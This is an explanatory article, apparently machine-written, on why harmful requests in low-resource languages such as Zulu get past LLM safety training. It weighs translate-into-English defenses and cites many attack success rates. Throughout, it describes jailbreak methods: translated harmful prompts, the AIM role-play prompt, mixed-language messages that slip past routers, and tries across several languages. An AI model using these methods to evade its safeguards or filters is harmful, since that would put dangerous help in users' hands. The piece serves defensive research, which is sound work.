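# Translating Non-English Prompts into English as a Defense Against Low-Resource-Language Jailbreaks

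## Why do harmful requests in low-resource languages get past safety training?

Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which learn to continue text from an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but the training works best in English. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) showed that OpenAI's GPT-4 often answered requests in Zulu that it refused in English. The attack required no extra tool except Google Translate. One defense is to translate each incoming request into English before it reaches a safety check or the main model. Whether that should work depends on why the requests get through.

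### Refusals, filters and jailbreaks

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text and little else. Developers then train it on examples of good replies, including refusals, and on human judgements of its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. If people prefer a refusal to burglary instructions, the language model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Companies also employ red teams, people who try to get harmful answers out of a model before its release so that developers can fix the problems they find.

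Many services add a safety filter, a classifier separate from the main model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. The filter may handle Zulu better or worse than the model does, so it could block a harmful request that the model would have answered or pass one that the model then refuses.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that receive a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on which requests the test contains and who judges the answers. An incoherent reply also counts as a failed attack, even though the model did not refuse the request.

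### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text for training models. Developers rarely publish the mix of languages in their training data, so researchers tend to estimate it from each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies a language as high-resource above 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. The number of speakers doesn't affect the classification, so Bengali is low-resource despite having about 285 million native speakers. Shares also vary widely among low-resource languages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) lists Swahili at 0.0095%, Zulu at 0.0011% and Xhosa at 0.0007%.

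Studies differ in how they group languages by resource level. Yong and colleagues used a separate classification, based on data availability, that puts Bengali in the middle tier and Hindi in the top one. An average for "low-resource languages" can therefore cover quite different languages from one study to another.

### Mismatched generalization

Pretraining covers many languages because the web does. Safety training covers far fewer, and most of its material is in English. As a result, the model can read and write some languages in which it has had almost no training in refusing harmful requests. Yong and colleagues call this mismatched generalization, a term from earlier work on jailbreaks by Wei and colleagues, meaning that safety training fails to extend to an area where the model's abilities do.

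Reviews and audits from 2026 support the claim about the training material. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic literature review, concludes that most alignment techniques were designed for high-resource languages, especially English. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) compares 20 datasets across Hausa, Swahili and French and finds that the type and severity of the gaps follow resource level on most but not all measures. On the effect of training, *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier research in which RLHF cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones.

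For these attacks to work, the model must be too weak in the language to refuse reliably but strong enough in it to give a useful answer. If it is too weak even for that, the attacker gets nonsense, so attack success does not always rise as the amount of training text falls. The 2023 results show this pattern clearly.

### The 2023 tests on GPT-4 and ChatGPT

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate each of the 520 harmful English instructions in AdvBench into twelve languages. They sent the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and translated its replies back into English. They sorted the replies into on-topic engagement with the request, refusal, and "unclear", which covered replies that were nonsense or neither helped nor refused. The table shows some of their results, with the tiers they assigned.

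| Language | Tier | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (untranslated) | High | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Italian | High | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% |
| Hindi | High | 6.54% | 91.92% | 1.54% |
| Thai | Mid | 10.38% | 85.96% | 3.66% |
| Bengali | Mid | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Zulu | Low | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
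| Hmong | Low | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | Low | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |

The attack worked on 5 of 520 requests in English and 276 in Zulu. An attacker can also try several languages for the same request. If a request counts as successful when at least one language in a group gets a harmful answer, the success rate is 79.04% for the four low-resource languages, 21.92% for the four mid-resource languages and 10.96% for the four high-resource languages. AIM, a popular English role-play prompt that tells the model to act as a character without scruples, succeeded 55.77% of the time on the same model.

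GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, the lowest refusal rate in the test, but the attack success rate in Hmong was only about half of Zulu's because two thirds of the replies were unclear. In some of these, GPT-4 repeated phrases until the text became incoherent. In others, it explained a sensitive word, such as what a virus is, without giving any instructions, or misread "script" as a theatre script. Sometimes it identified the language and translated the request into English. GPT-4's limited ability in Hmong protected users more than its refusals did, and this protection should shrink as models get better at the language.

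When GPT-4 did answer, its responses were often coherent and on topic once translated back. They were less detailed than the English responses obtained with AIM, which Yong and colleagues tentatively attribute to GPT-4 writing better in high-resource languages.

Deng and colleagues studied the same problem with better translations. In a pilot with 15 machine-translated harmful prompts in 30 languages, ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to about 55% in low-resource ones. For the main study they built MultiJail, which combines the original 15 English prompts with 300 from a red-teaming dataset released by Anthropic. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages: Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese (high-resource), Arabic, Korean and Thai (medium), and Bengali, Swahili and Javanese (low). A separate group of native speakers checked a random sample,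 with a target pass rate above 97%.

"Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models" distinguishes two situations. In the accidental one, a person asks a harmful question in their own language and runs into weak safeguards without meaning to. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of these prompts in English, 4.34% in high-resource languages and 14.92% in low-resource ones. Its rate in Bengali was 28.25%. GPT-4's figures were 0.95% in English, 3.60% in high-resource languages and 10.16% in low-resource ones. These results are the source of the often-repeated statement that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to meet harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones.

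In the deliberate case, an attacker puts the English AIM prompt in front of the translated question. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers was then 72.06% in English and averaged 80.92% in the other languages, while GPT-4's rates were 28.25% and 40.71%. The resource tier no longer made much difference. Deng and colleagues suspect that the malicious instruction dominates the outcome. If so, translation into English would remove only a modest part of the risk from an attacker who already has a good jailbreak prompt, since the English rates are already high.

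The choice of languages probably explains much of the gap between the 53% that Yong and colleagues found for Zulu and the 10% that Deng and colleagues found for their low-resource tier. Both studies tested the same version of GPT-4, and their results nearly match on Bengali, the only one of Deng and colleagues' low-resource languages that Yong and colleagues also used. The rate for Bengali was 13.27% on machine-translated AdvBench and 12.7% on human-translated MultiJail. Zulu has far less text on the web than Bengali.

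### The gap in newer models

Both of those results are now three years old, and plain translation has become a much weaker attack on commercial models. Marx and Dunaiski machine-translated MultiJail prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Zulu and Xhosa, kept the 47 with the best translation scores, and sent each as a single message to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3-mini. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. English had the lowest rate of harmful answers for every model, but the effect of language was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), and a test with 47 prompts would probably have detected only a large effect.

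Marx and Dunaiski compare these rates with 83.49% for Swahili in Deng and colleagues' study, but this comparison overstates the improvement. ChatGPT's accidental-case average across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese was 14.92%, with Bengali at 28.25%, so Swahili cannot have been above 17%. The 83.49% figure fits only the runs with AIM.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They ran all of MultiJail ten times on each of 61 configurations, made up of 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at up to four randomness settings each. GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses. Most of the models were smaller, cheaper versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

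A raw attack success rate mixes up several causes of failure, so Zhang and colleagues fitted a model from educational testing, where the same mathematics separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The probability that model *j* responds safely to prompt *i* in language *L* is

P(safe) = σ( α_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The ability terms are θ, the model's general robustness, and δ, how much better or worse it is in language *L*. The difficulty terms are β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ, the difficulty of the language as a whole, and τ, any extra difficulty this prompt has in this language. The factor α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

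The GPT and Claude models were mostly less safe outside English (negative δ), which is the familiar pattern. Grok and DeepSeek showed the reverse. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English: all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, or 35.4% and 18.8% with its reasoning mode off. Translating a Bengali request into English before such a model answers it could nearly double the chance of a harmful reply.

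Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had failed to understand the Bengali. Replies that showed such a failure made up about 2% of the Grok sample, and removing them changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The reversal also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, a separate multilingual test set, though there it involved more GPT configurations and fewer Grok ones. Zhang and colleagues have no explanation for the mechanism.

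Native speakers rated 945 of MultiJail's translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found 40 poor or unintelligible. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". But translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. Prompts that were more difficult than their English versions, after allowing for the language's overall effect, were most common in Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%), against 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Low-resource languages still produce more failures on particular prompts, even where their average failure rate no longer stands out.

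By contrast, small open models often fail to refuse harmful requests in low-resource languages. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In the low-resource languages, refusal rates ranged from 28.8% for Qwen to 70.3% for Gemma. As with Hmong, a model may fail to refuse without giving a harmful answer, so these figures do not convert directly into attack success rates. Anyone can download these models and run them without a company's filters.

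There is little evidence for the largest models. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, but none of these is a low-resource language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which describes a joint test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B by AI safety institutes, found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English and that jailbreak protection was the weakest area.

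### From the cause to a defense

Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside a model when it fails to refuse a harmful request. One view is that the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts are too close together in languages other than English. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) attributes this view to Wang and colleagues (2025). *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) similarly finds that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the model's English representations of harm, though it describes its evidence as correlational.

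Aziz and colleagues argue that models mostly do represent whether a low-resource-language prompt is harmful, but fail to act on it. They took the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each prompt, averaged them separately for harmful and harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a direction along which they could score any new prompt for harmfulness. In most low-resource languages, the score still separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with an AUC above 0.85 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But harmful prompts scored lower than their high-resource equivalents, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. When Aziz and colleagues added more of the direction to the activations, refusals came back in many cases, though the low-resource languages needed a larger addition.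 This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activations changed whether the model refused. However, the evidence comes from three small models, which still didn't refuse some prompts after the addition.

The dispute matters less for translation than for repairing the model itself. Whether the signal of harm is missing in Zulu or only too faint, an English version of the request should bring it up to the strength at which the model learned to refuse. This is an inference from how the failure works, and it assumes a model that is safer in English than in Zulu, as GPT-4 was. The attackers in Yong and colleagues' test needed only a public translation service. A provider can run the same service in the opposite direction, so that the Zulu request reaches the filter or the model in English. GPT-4 refused 515 of the 520 requests when they were in English.

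## How does a translate-first pipeline work?

A translate-first pipeline puts a translator in front of the parts of a chat service that work best in English. In the longest version, the service detects the language of a request, decides whether to translate it, translates it, runs a safety check on the English text, generates an answer, checks the answer, and translates it back. Simpler versions skip some of these steps.

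Suppose two people send requests in Zulu. One asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the other asks how to break into a house without the owner noticing.

### The steps in order

A small classifier first guesses the language of the text, and for both requests it should return Zulu. It is more likely to misidentify the language of short or mixed-language messages. In *Translate, then Detect*, a study of toxicity filters in 17 languages, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) point out that abusive text online often mixes languages and uses odd or deliberately altered spelling.

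A router then sends English text straight to the safety check and everything else to the translator. Messages that mix languages can defeat this step. In the deliberate attacks that Deng and colleagues tested, an English role-play prompt came before a question in another language. A detector that gives the whole message a single label might well label it English, and the router would then send the question to the safety check untranslated. Labelling each sentence separately should fix this, and so should translating every message whatever its label.

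The pipeline also needs a rule for text whose language the detector can't identify. Alibaba Cloud sells a moderation service that returns an error code when it cannot identify a language or does not support it, so the calling application must decide what to do with the request. Letting it through unchecked leaves a gap for the rarest languages, but blocking it shuts out people writing in those languages.

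Google Cloud's Model Armor, a filter service that companies place around a language model, used to have a gap of this kind. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, until February 2026 it skipped a request if the application declared one language and automatic detection found another. It now uses the declared language. An application that declares the wrong language will presumably get a poor check, but the declaration is optional. If the application leaves it out, Model Armor detects the language itself, as described in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses*.

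The translator may be a dedicated system, such as Google Translate or Meta's open NLLB model, or a general language model prompted to translate. Safety training can make a general model refuse to translate harmful text. Bell and colleagues saw this with Llama 3.1 8B, most often in Thai. The model refused much less often in lower-resource languages such as Amharic and Tamil, but the texts came from different datasets, so language may not be the only reason.

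If the translator refuses a request, the filter may receive a harmless English sentence such as "I can't help with that" instead of the translation, and will then probably label the request safe. The pipeline should therefore treat a refusal as a warning about the request. Another remedy is to train the translator further. When Bell and colleagues trained the same Llama model on translation examples, it refused less often in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of texts in five languages that the original model had apparently refused, and found that the retrained model had translated all of them.

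The safety filter now receives two English sentences. It should label the rice question safe and the burglary question unsafe. If it does, the pipeline refuses the second request. The user may not be able to read that refusal. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software library for adding such checks, can refuse in the user's own language, but NVIDIA's *Content Safety* lists only nine languages, and the library uses English for all others. If the filter mistakenly blocked a Zulu speaker's harmless question, the refusal would be in English unless the pipeline also translated it into Zulu.

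Filters miss some harmful requests, so the burglary question may get through. The main model may still refuse to answer it because of its own safety training. Depending on the design, the model receives either the Zulu or the English text. If it answers, the filter can check the answer too. This check may catch what the first one missed, because a description of how to defeat a lock is easier to recognize than a vaguely worded question. If the model answers the rice question in English, the pipeline translates the answer into Zulu for the person who asked.

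### Three designs

In check-only translation, the pipeline translates the request into English for the filter, then discards the translation. The main model receives the original Zulu request and answers in Zulu. Since users read the model's original answer, a translation error can hurt a harmless user only by causing a wrong block. If the provider also wants to check the answer, it must translate that into English too, but the user never sees the translation.

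The provider needs to control the translator, the filter and the route between the user and the model, but nothing inside the model. The filter can come from another company. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a filter that classifies standalone text, and such a filter can classify a translation as easily as the original prompt.

In the full English pipeline, the main model receives only the English translation. It answers in English, and the translator turns the answer into Zulu. The model's English safety training applies directly, so the design offers some protection even without a filter. A filter, if there is one, can read both the request and the answer with no extra translation. But every harmless user depends on two translations, one of the request and one of the answer.

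The provider also has to make sure that everything the model reads is in English, including earlier turns of the conversation and any documents that users upload. Otherwise a harmful request could still reach the model in a language such as Zulu.

In self-translation, the main model also does the translating. The provider can use two calls, where the first asks the model for a translation and the second sends only the English text in a fresh conversation. This is the same as the full English pipeline except for the translator. Alternatively, a single prompt can tell the model to translate the request and then answer it. This is simpler, but the Zulu text stays in the model's context while it answers, so the model may behave differently than it would on English alone.

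Self-translation requires the least from the provider, which needs to control only the prompts. The quality of the translation depends on how well the main model reads the language, and a model with little Zulu in its training data may translate Zulu poorly. The model may also follow an instruction inside the text it is supposed to translate.

| Design | Text the filter receives | Text the main model receives | What the provider must control |
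|---|---|---|---|
| Check-only translation | English translation | Original | Translator, filter and route to the model |
| Full English pipeline | English translation, if there is a filter | English translation | Translation both ways and everything the model reads |
| Self-translation in two calls | English translation, if there is a filter | Original in the first call, English in the second | Both prompts and what passes between the calls |
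| Self-translation in one call | Usually none before the answer | Original, followed by the model's own translation | The prompt |

All three designs can sit in front of a closed model, one that the provider can reach only by sending it text. This gives them an advantage over retraining the model on multilingual jailbreaks, which requires access to the model itself, as *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) points out. None of the designs protects a model that attackers can download or reach without going through the pipeline.

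### The arithmetic of attack success

An attack on check-only translation succeeds when two things happen. The filter has to miss the translated request, and the model then has to comply with the original:

Attack success (check-only) = P(filter misses the translation) × P(model complies with the original, given the miss)

Suppose, for illustration, that the filter misses 30% of harmful requests. In a test by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of the Zulu requests. If whether the filter misses a request is independent of whether GPT-4 answers it harmfully, the attack success rate is 0.30 × 0.53, or about 16%. Under this assumption, a filter that catches 70% of harmful requests removes 70% of the successful attacks in any language.

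The assumption is convenient but may well be wrong. The filter misses 30% of requests and the model complies with 53%, so based on these figures alone, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 30%. It would be 30% if the model complied with every request the filter missed, and 0% if it refused or misunderstood them all.

Some requests are more obviously harmful than others, which probably pushes the attack success rate above 16%. In a test where half the requests are blatant and half are mildly worded, the filter might miss 10% of the blatant ones and 50% of the mild ones, and the model might comply with 33% of the blatant ones and 73% of the mild ones. The averages are still 30% and 53%, but the attack success rate is now (0.10 × 0.33 + 0.50 × 0.73) / 2, or about 20%. The rate is higher because mild wording helps the same requests get past both defenses.

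If a Zulu request is so badly written that its English translation is nonsense, the filter will probably pass it, but the main model may not understand it either. This could matter quite a lot, since almost 30% of GPT-4's replies to the Zulu requests were unclear.

An attacker can also try several languages, and trying four low-resource ones raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 to 79%. The English translations of the four versions should be nearly the same, so the filter will tend to pass all of them or block all of them. If we again use the invented 30% miss rate and assume that GPT-4's compliance is independent of the filter's verdict, the success rate over the four languages would be about 24%.

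Tests that use machine-translated prompts may also overstate how well the defense works. When a service translates its own Zulu output back into English, it may recover the original request more accurately than it would one written by a Zulu speaker. If so, a filter will miss fewer harmful requests in these tests than in actual use.

The formula for the full English pipeline without a filter has only one term:

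Attack success (full pipeline) = P(model complies with the English translation)

If the translations are faithful, the attack success rate should be close to the model's English rate, about 1% for GPT-4. Adding the filter with the 30% miss rate would lower it to about 0.3%, again assuming that the filter and the model fail independently. The same formula applies to self-translation in two calls, using the model's own translation. For self-translation in one call, the result can't be calculated from the model's English and Zulu rates, so the whole pipeline has to be tested.

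The full pipeline does far better than check-only translation by these numbers because GPT-4 was so much safer in English than in Zulu. The order reverses for Grok, which gave more unsafe answers in English (22.0%) than in Bengali (12.3%). With the same filter, the full pipeline would let through about 6.6% of harmful Bengali requests and check-only translation about 3.7%. A provider should therefore measure its own model's safety in both languages before choosing an approach.

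The full pipeline also does little against AIM or any other jailbreak that works in English. If an attacker wrote AIM in Zulu, a good translator would turn it back into an effective English jailbreak, and only a filter or a check of the answer could stop it.

Checking the answer as well multiplies either formula by the chance that the filter misses a harmful answer. If that chance were also 30%, the figure for check-only translation would fall from 16% to about 5%. But independence is less plausible here, because the same filter judges the same subject twice and may handle a topic badly in both the request and the answer.

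### What a bad translation does

The designs also fail in different ways when the translator makes a mistake. A translation error in MultiJail turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and a translator could make the same error when translating a would-be car thief's request into English.

In check-only translation, the filter sees the English translation, but the main model receives the original prompt. Suppose the translator turns a question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car, and the filter passes it. If the main model understands the original language but fails to refuse, it gives the user the hot-wiring instructions.

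In the full English pipeline, the model also receives the question about warming a car and answers it, so the translation error makes the attack fail, much as GPT-4's weak Hmong did. The same kind of error can hurt harmless users. If a question about a medicine is mistranslated, the model could give a fluent answer about something else, and the user may not notice unless the answer repeats the question.

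A translator can soften the wording of a request without changing what it asks for, for example by replacing a slur or a threat with something polite. The model then receives a milder-looking request and may give an answer that helps the attacker. Moderation API, which makes software for human moderators, designed its translation feature to keep slurs and coded language intact because those words often decide whether a text breaks the rules. A general translation service may not be designed to do this.

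This account is reasoned from how the components fit together, and the evidence covers only the filter. Bell and colleagues compared an English filter applied to translations with a multilingual filter applied to the originals. The English filter's advantage grew with translation quality, as measured by CometKiwi, an automatic quality score. This held with both Llama and NLLB as translators, though the advantage was more sensitive to quality with NLLB. The result fits the prediction that a poor translation weakens the filter. But the texts were toxic comments, not requests for harmful help. Bell and colleagues also warn that the datasets for the various languages differ in source and labelling, so they can show a general trend but not how well translation works in any one language.

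The closest thing to evidence that a translator's errors can defeat an attack comes from tests by Yong and colleagues, in which GPT-4 misread some requests. GPT-4 was reading the original text, so this supports the idea that a misunderstanding can defeat an attack, but it does not measure how often a translator's errors would do so.

Providers could try to catch bad translations. CometKiwi can score a translation without a correct human translation to compare it against, so a pipeline could in principle score each one as it arrives. Check-only translation could then block or review the low-scoring ones, and the full pipeline could ask the user to rephrase.

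### What providers document

Google Cloud comes closest to describing check-only translation in a commercial product. According to its *Model Armor overview*, the service inspects the prompt, the main model receives the prompt or a cleaned-up version of it, and the service then inspects the response. It also works with models on other companies' clouds. In its March 2026 release notes, Google Cloud reports improving "the translation process" for non-English requests.

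Google Cloud does not name the target language, but its regional restrictions suggest that it is English. Google Cloud states that in regions without multi-language detection, the detectors for jailbreaks and harmful content support only English. Model Armor therefore probably translates other languages into English and passes the result to these detectors. The main model would still receive the user's original prompt.

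Google Cloud's *Feature availability for templates by region* lists eight places, including India, Singapore and Brazil, where multi-language detection does not work if the customer requires its data to stay in the country, because some features depend on services that may process data elsewhere. A company in India that keeps this requirement would be screening Bengali requests with detectors that support only English. If it lifts the requirement, it gets the feature back, but its users' messages may leave the country.

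Even where the feature is available, a customer has to switch it on, either for each request or in the Model Armor template that holds the customer's settings. Bifrost, a gateway that passes requests between applications and AI services, does not forward the per-request setting, so its users would have to rely on the template. In 2025 Google Cloud listed nine languages in which it had tested the jailbreak and harmful-content filters, none of them low-resource, and cautioned that results in others might vary.

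Alibaba Cloud's moderation service also returns an English translation with its verdict, but apparently for a different purpose. Alibaba Cloud says the translation arrives after moderation is complete, to help people who review the text by hand, and does not suggest that the filter itself reads it. The service covers 38 languages, including Bengali but not Swahili, Javanese or Zulu.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, instead publishes a list of supported languages for each type of check. *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that the checks are "ineffective" in any other language and does not mention translation. The list for harmful content and prompt attacks includes Swahili and Javanese but not Zulu. Zulu is on the list for denied topics, which are subjects that a customer chooses to forbid. A customer with Zulu-speaking users could translate their messages into English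 before sending them to the content filter, but it would have to build that step itself.

Other providers avoid translation by using multilingual embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, even in different languages. Cohere's *Cross-Lingual Content Moderation* explains how to train a filter on these embeddings using only English examples.

Bell and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, make the clearest recommendation to translate before moderating. They advise anyone moderating in many languages to treat translation followed by an English filter as "a robust baseline", and as a strong first choice when no suitable data exists to train a filter in the original language. They add that this approach is most promising where translation quality is high, which is less common for low-resource languages.

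## How much does attack success fall when the model works in English?

The formula for the full English pipeline predicts that translation reduces attack success to roughly the model's rate in English. No published study seems to have tested this by translating harmful requests into English, having a model answer in English, and translating its answers back. The evidence comes from experiments on parts of that pipeline and from comparisons of how often models give harmful answers in English and in other languages.

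### The language of the prompt and the language of the answer

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *English as Defense Proxy*, came closest in a preliminary study on MultiJail. Models might comply with harmful requests in low-resource languages because they fail to detect the harm, or because they detect it but have not learned to refuse in those languages. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers varied the language of the prompt and the language of the answer separately in two small open models, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. When the two languages differed, they set the answer language with an English instruction such as "Please answer in Javanese". The table shows the attack success rates.

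| Model | Prompt | Answer | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Target language | Target language | 2.08% | 5.17% | 18.79% |
| Llama-3-8B | English | Target language | 1.93% | 2.59% | 13.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | Target language | English | 1.19% | 0.86% | 2.89% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Target language | Target language | 10.62% | 31.99% | 28.04% |
| DeepSeek-7B | English | Target language | 5.97% | 22.79% | 27.10% |
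| DeepSeek-7B | Target language | English | 5.31% | 6.80% | 4.05% |

In low-resource languages, an English prompt cut Llama's attack success rate by less than a third and left DeepSeek's almost unchanged, while an English answer cut both by about 85%. A model is very likely to understand a request in English, so Zhang, Guo and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is in refusing in the low-resource language. This fits Aziz and colleagues' argument that small models mostly represent the harm in such prompts but fail to act on it.

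For these two models, translating the request into English but having the model answer directly in Zulu would give up most of the protection, though it would save the second translation and perhaps give more natural Zulu. The loss would be much smaller in high-resource languages, where an English prompt alone nearly halved the attack success rate on DeepSeek and an English answer did only slightly better.

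The table has no separate row for the full English pipeline, in which both the prompt and the answer are in English. That combination appears only within the high-resource average, because English is one of that tier's four languages. My best reading of the table is that the pipeline does at least as well as the rows with English answers, since switching the prompt to English lowered the attack success rate in every tier.

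 Translating the answer back should not add harm, though it might lose some.

The experiment also gives the English prompts an advantage because they were MultiJail's original English sentences, which is equivalent to using a perfect translator. Both models are small and old by now.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues also kept only the prompts for which a model used the requested language in all three set-ups. A live service cannot drop the other prompts. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test of persuasive jailbreaks in Indian languages, one model answered a Punjabi prompt in Telugu, and the attack success rate on Punjabi prompts depended on whether the researchers enforced the answer language. The filtering may also have lowered the attack success rates. Llama's undefended rate in low-resource languages was 18.79% on the filtered prompts, compared with 25.1% in the main experiments of *English as Defense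 Proxy*.

### Newer models with web access

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each model received a harmful request and a link to a web page that directly helps with it. The model decided whether to fetch the page and, if it did, wrote an answer. The researchers could translate the request, the page or the required answer while keeping the rest in English.

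Every model fetched the page more often, on average, when the request was translated out of English. The four commercial models fetched it for 39.1% of English requests and 70.9% of requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 21.3% in English to 77.4% in Igbo. The commercial models fetched pages for harmless requests about 95% of the time in both English and Igbo, so the increase was not just a general tendency to fetch more pages.

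The commercial models fetched the page and then gave a harmful answer in an average of 17.7% of cases in English and between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other six languages. They answered English requests mostly in English and translated requests mostly in the user's language. The comparison is therefore close to one between the full English pipeline, again with a perfect translator, and no defense. The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary chat, since the page already contains the harmful material.

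The effect of the answer language looks different from the 2025 result. With the request in English and the page translated, Nawal and colleagues told the models to answer either in English or in the language of the page. Among the cases where a commercial model fetched the page both times, 50.3% of answers were harmful when given in English and 57.4% when given in the page's language. Almost all of the rise came from Chinese and Hindi, where the rate increased by 12.3 percentage points. In Igbo and Swahili the rate increased by 1.4 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The increase was small partly because GPT-4.1 became much less harmful in Swahili.

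The finding that the answer language matters more than the prompt language may not carry over to commercial models. In this test, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 were about as safe when they answered an English request in Igbo or Swahili as when they answered it in English, so most of the gain would come from translating the request. I would not put much weight on either pattern alone.

 

The full pipeline uses an English prompt and an English answer. Neither experiment showed a general advantage in moving either one out of English, except for small models that could not write the other language well.

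The language of the rest of the model's context seems to matter too. When Nawal and colleagues translated the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) and the web tool's description out of English, the share of harmful requests for which the commercial models fetched pages rose by 5.8 to 12.1 percentage points. A provider that translates user messages into English should presumably keep its own instructions in English too.

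### Asking the model to think in English

The simplest way to make a model work in English is to instruct it to do so. *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced the XSafety test set, added one sentence to each non-English query, asking ChatGPT to think in English and then answer in the original language. Unsafe answers fell by 42% on average.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which the prompt told the model to answer as well as think in English. In low-resource languages, the attack success rate fell from 25.1% to 5.40% for Llama-3-8B and from 29.7% to 12.38% for DeepSeek-7B. These drops of 78% and 58% are larger than the 42% for ChatGPT, though the models and test sets differ. They didn't measure how the prompt affected the usefulness of answers, because the answers were in the wrong language for the multilingual test.

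E-Proxy, the paper's own proposal, did better still. It fine-tunes the model on harmful English requests, each with an instruction to answer in another language, paired with a refusal in that language. Attack success in low-resource languages fell to 0.11% for Llama and 0.95% for DeepSeek, while Llama's accuracy on multilingual multiple-choice questions fell only from 47.0% to 44.2%. Fine-tuning on translated requests and refusals lowered Llama's attack success to 2.01% but cut the model's accuracy to 25.2%. A provider that can retrain its model therefore has a strong alternative to translation.

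Instructions to think in English may do less for reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer, often already in English. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested whether English reasoning lowers attack success. For each MultiJail prompt in Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali, they replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for the English version of the same prompt. The average attack success rate barely changed, from 16.09% to 16.03% for Qwen3-8B and from 8.41% to 7.99% for Gemma 4 12B.

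On Nepali translations of AdvBench, Qwen3-8B reasoned safely and then gave an unsafe answer in 13.97% of cases. Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the model uses its reasoning less when it writes in a lower-resource language, and they found that attack success was generally higher when the model used its reasoning less. Like the 2025 experiment, these results point to the answer as the source of much of the problem, at least for small open models. A provider therefore can't count on English reasoning as a substitute for an English answer.

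### What the English rates predict

Several studies report attack success rates for the same model on the same requests in both English and low-resource languages. The difference shows how much a faithful translation could reduce attack success.

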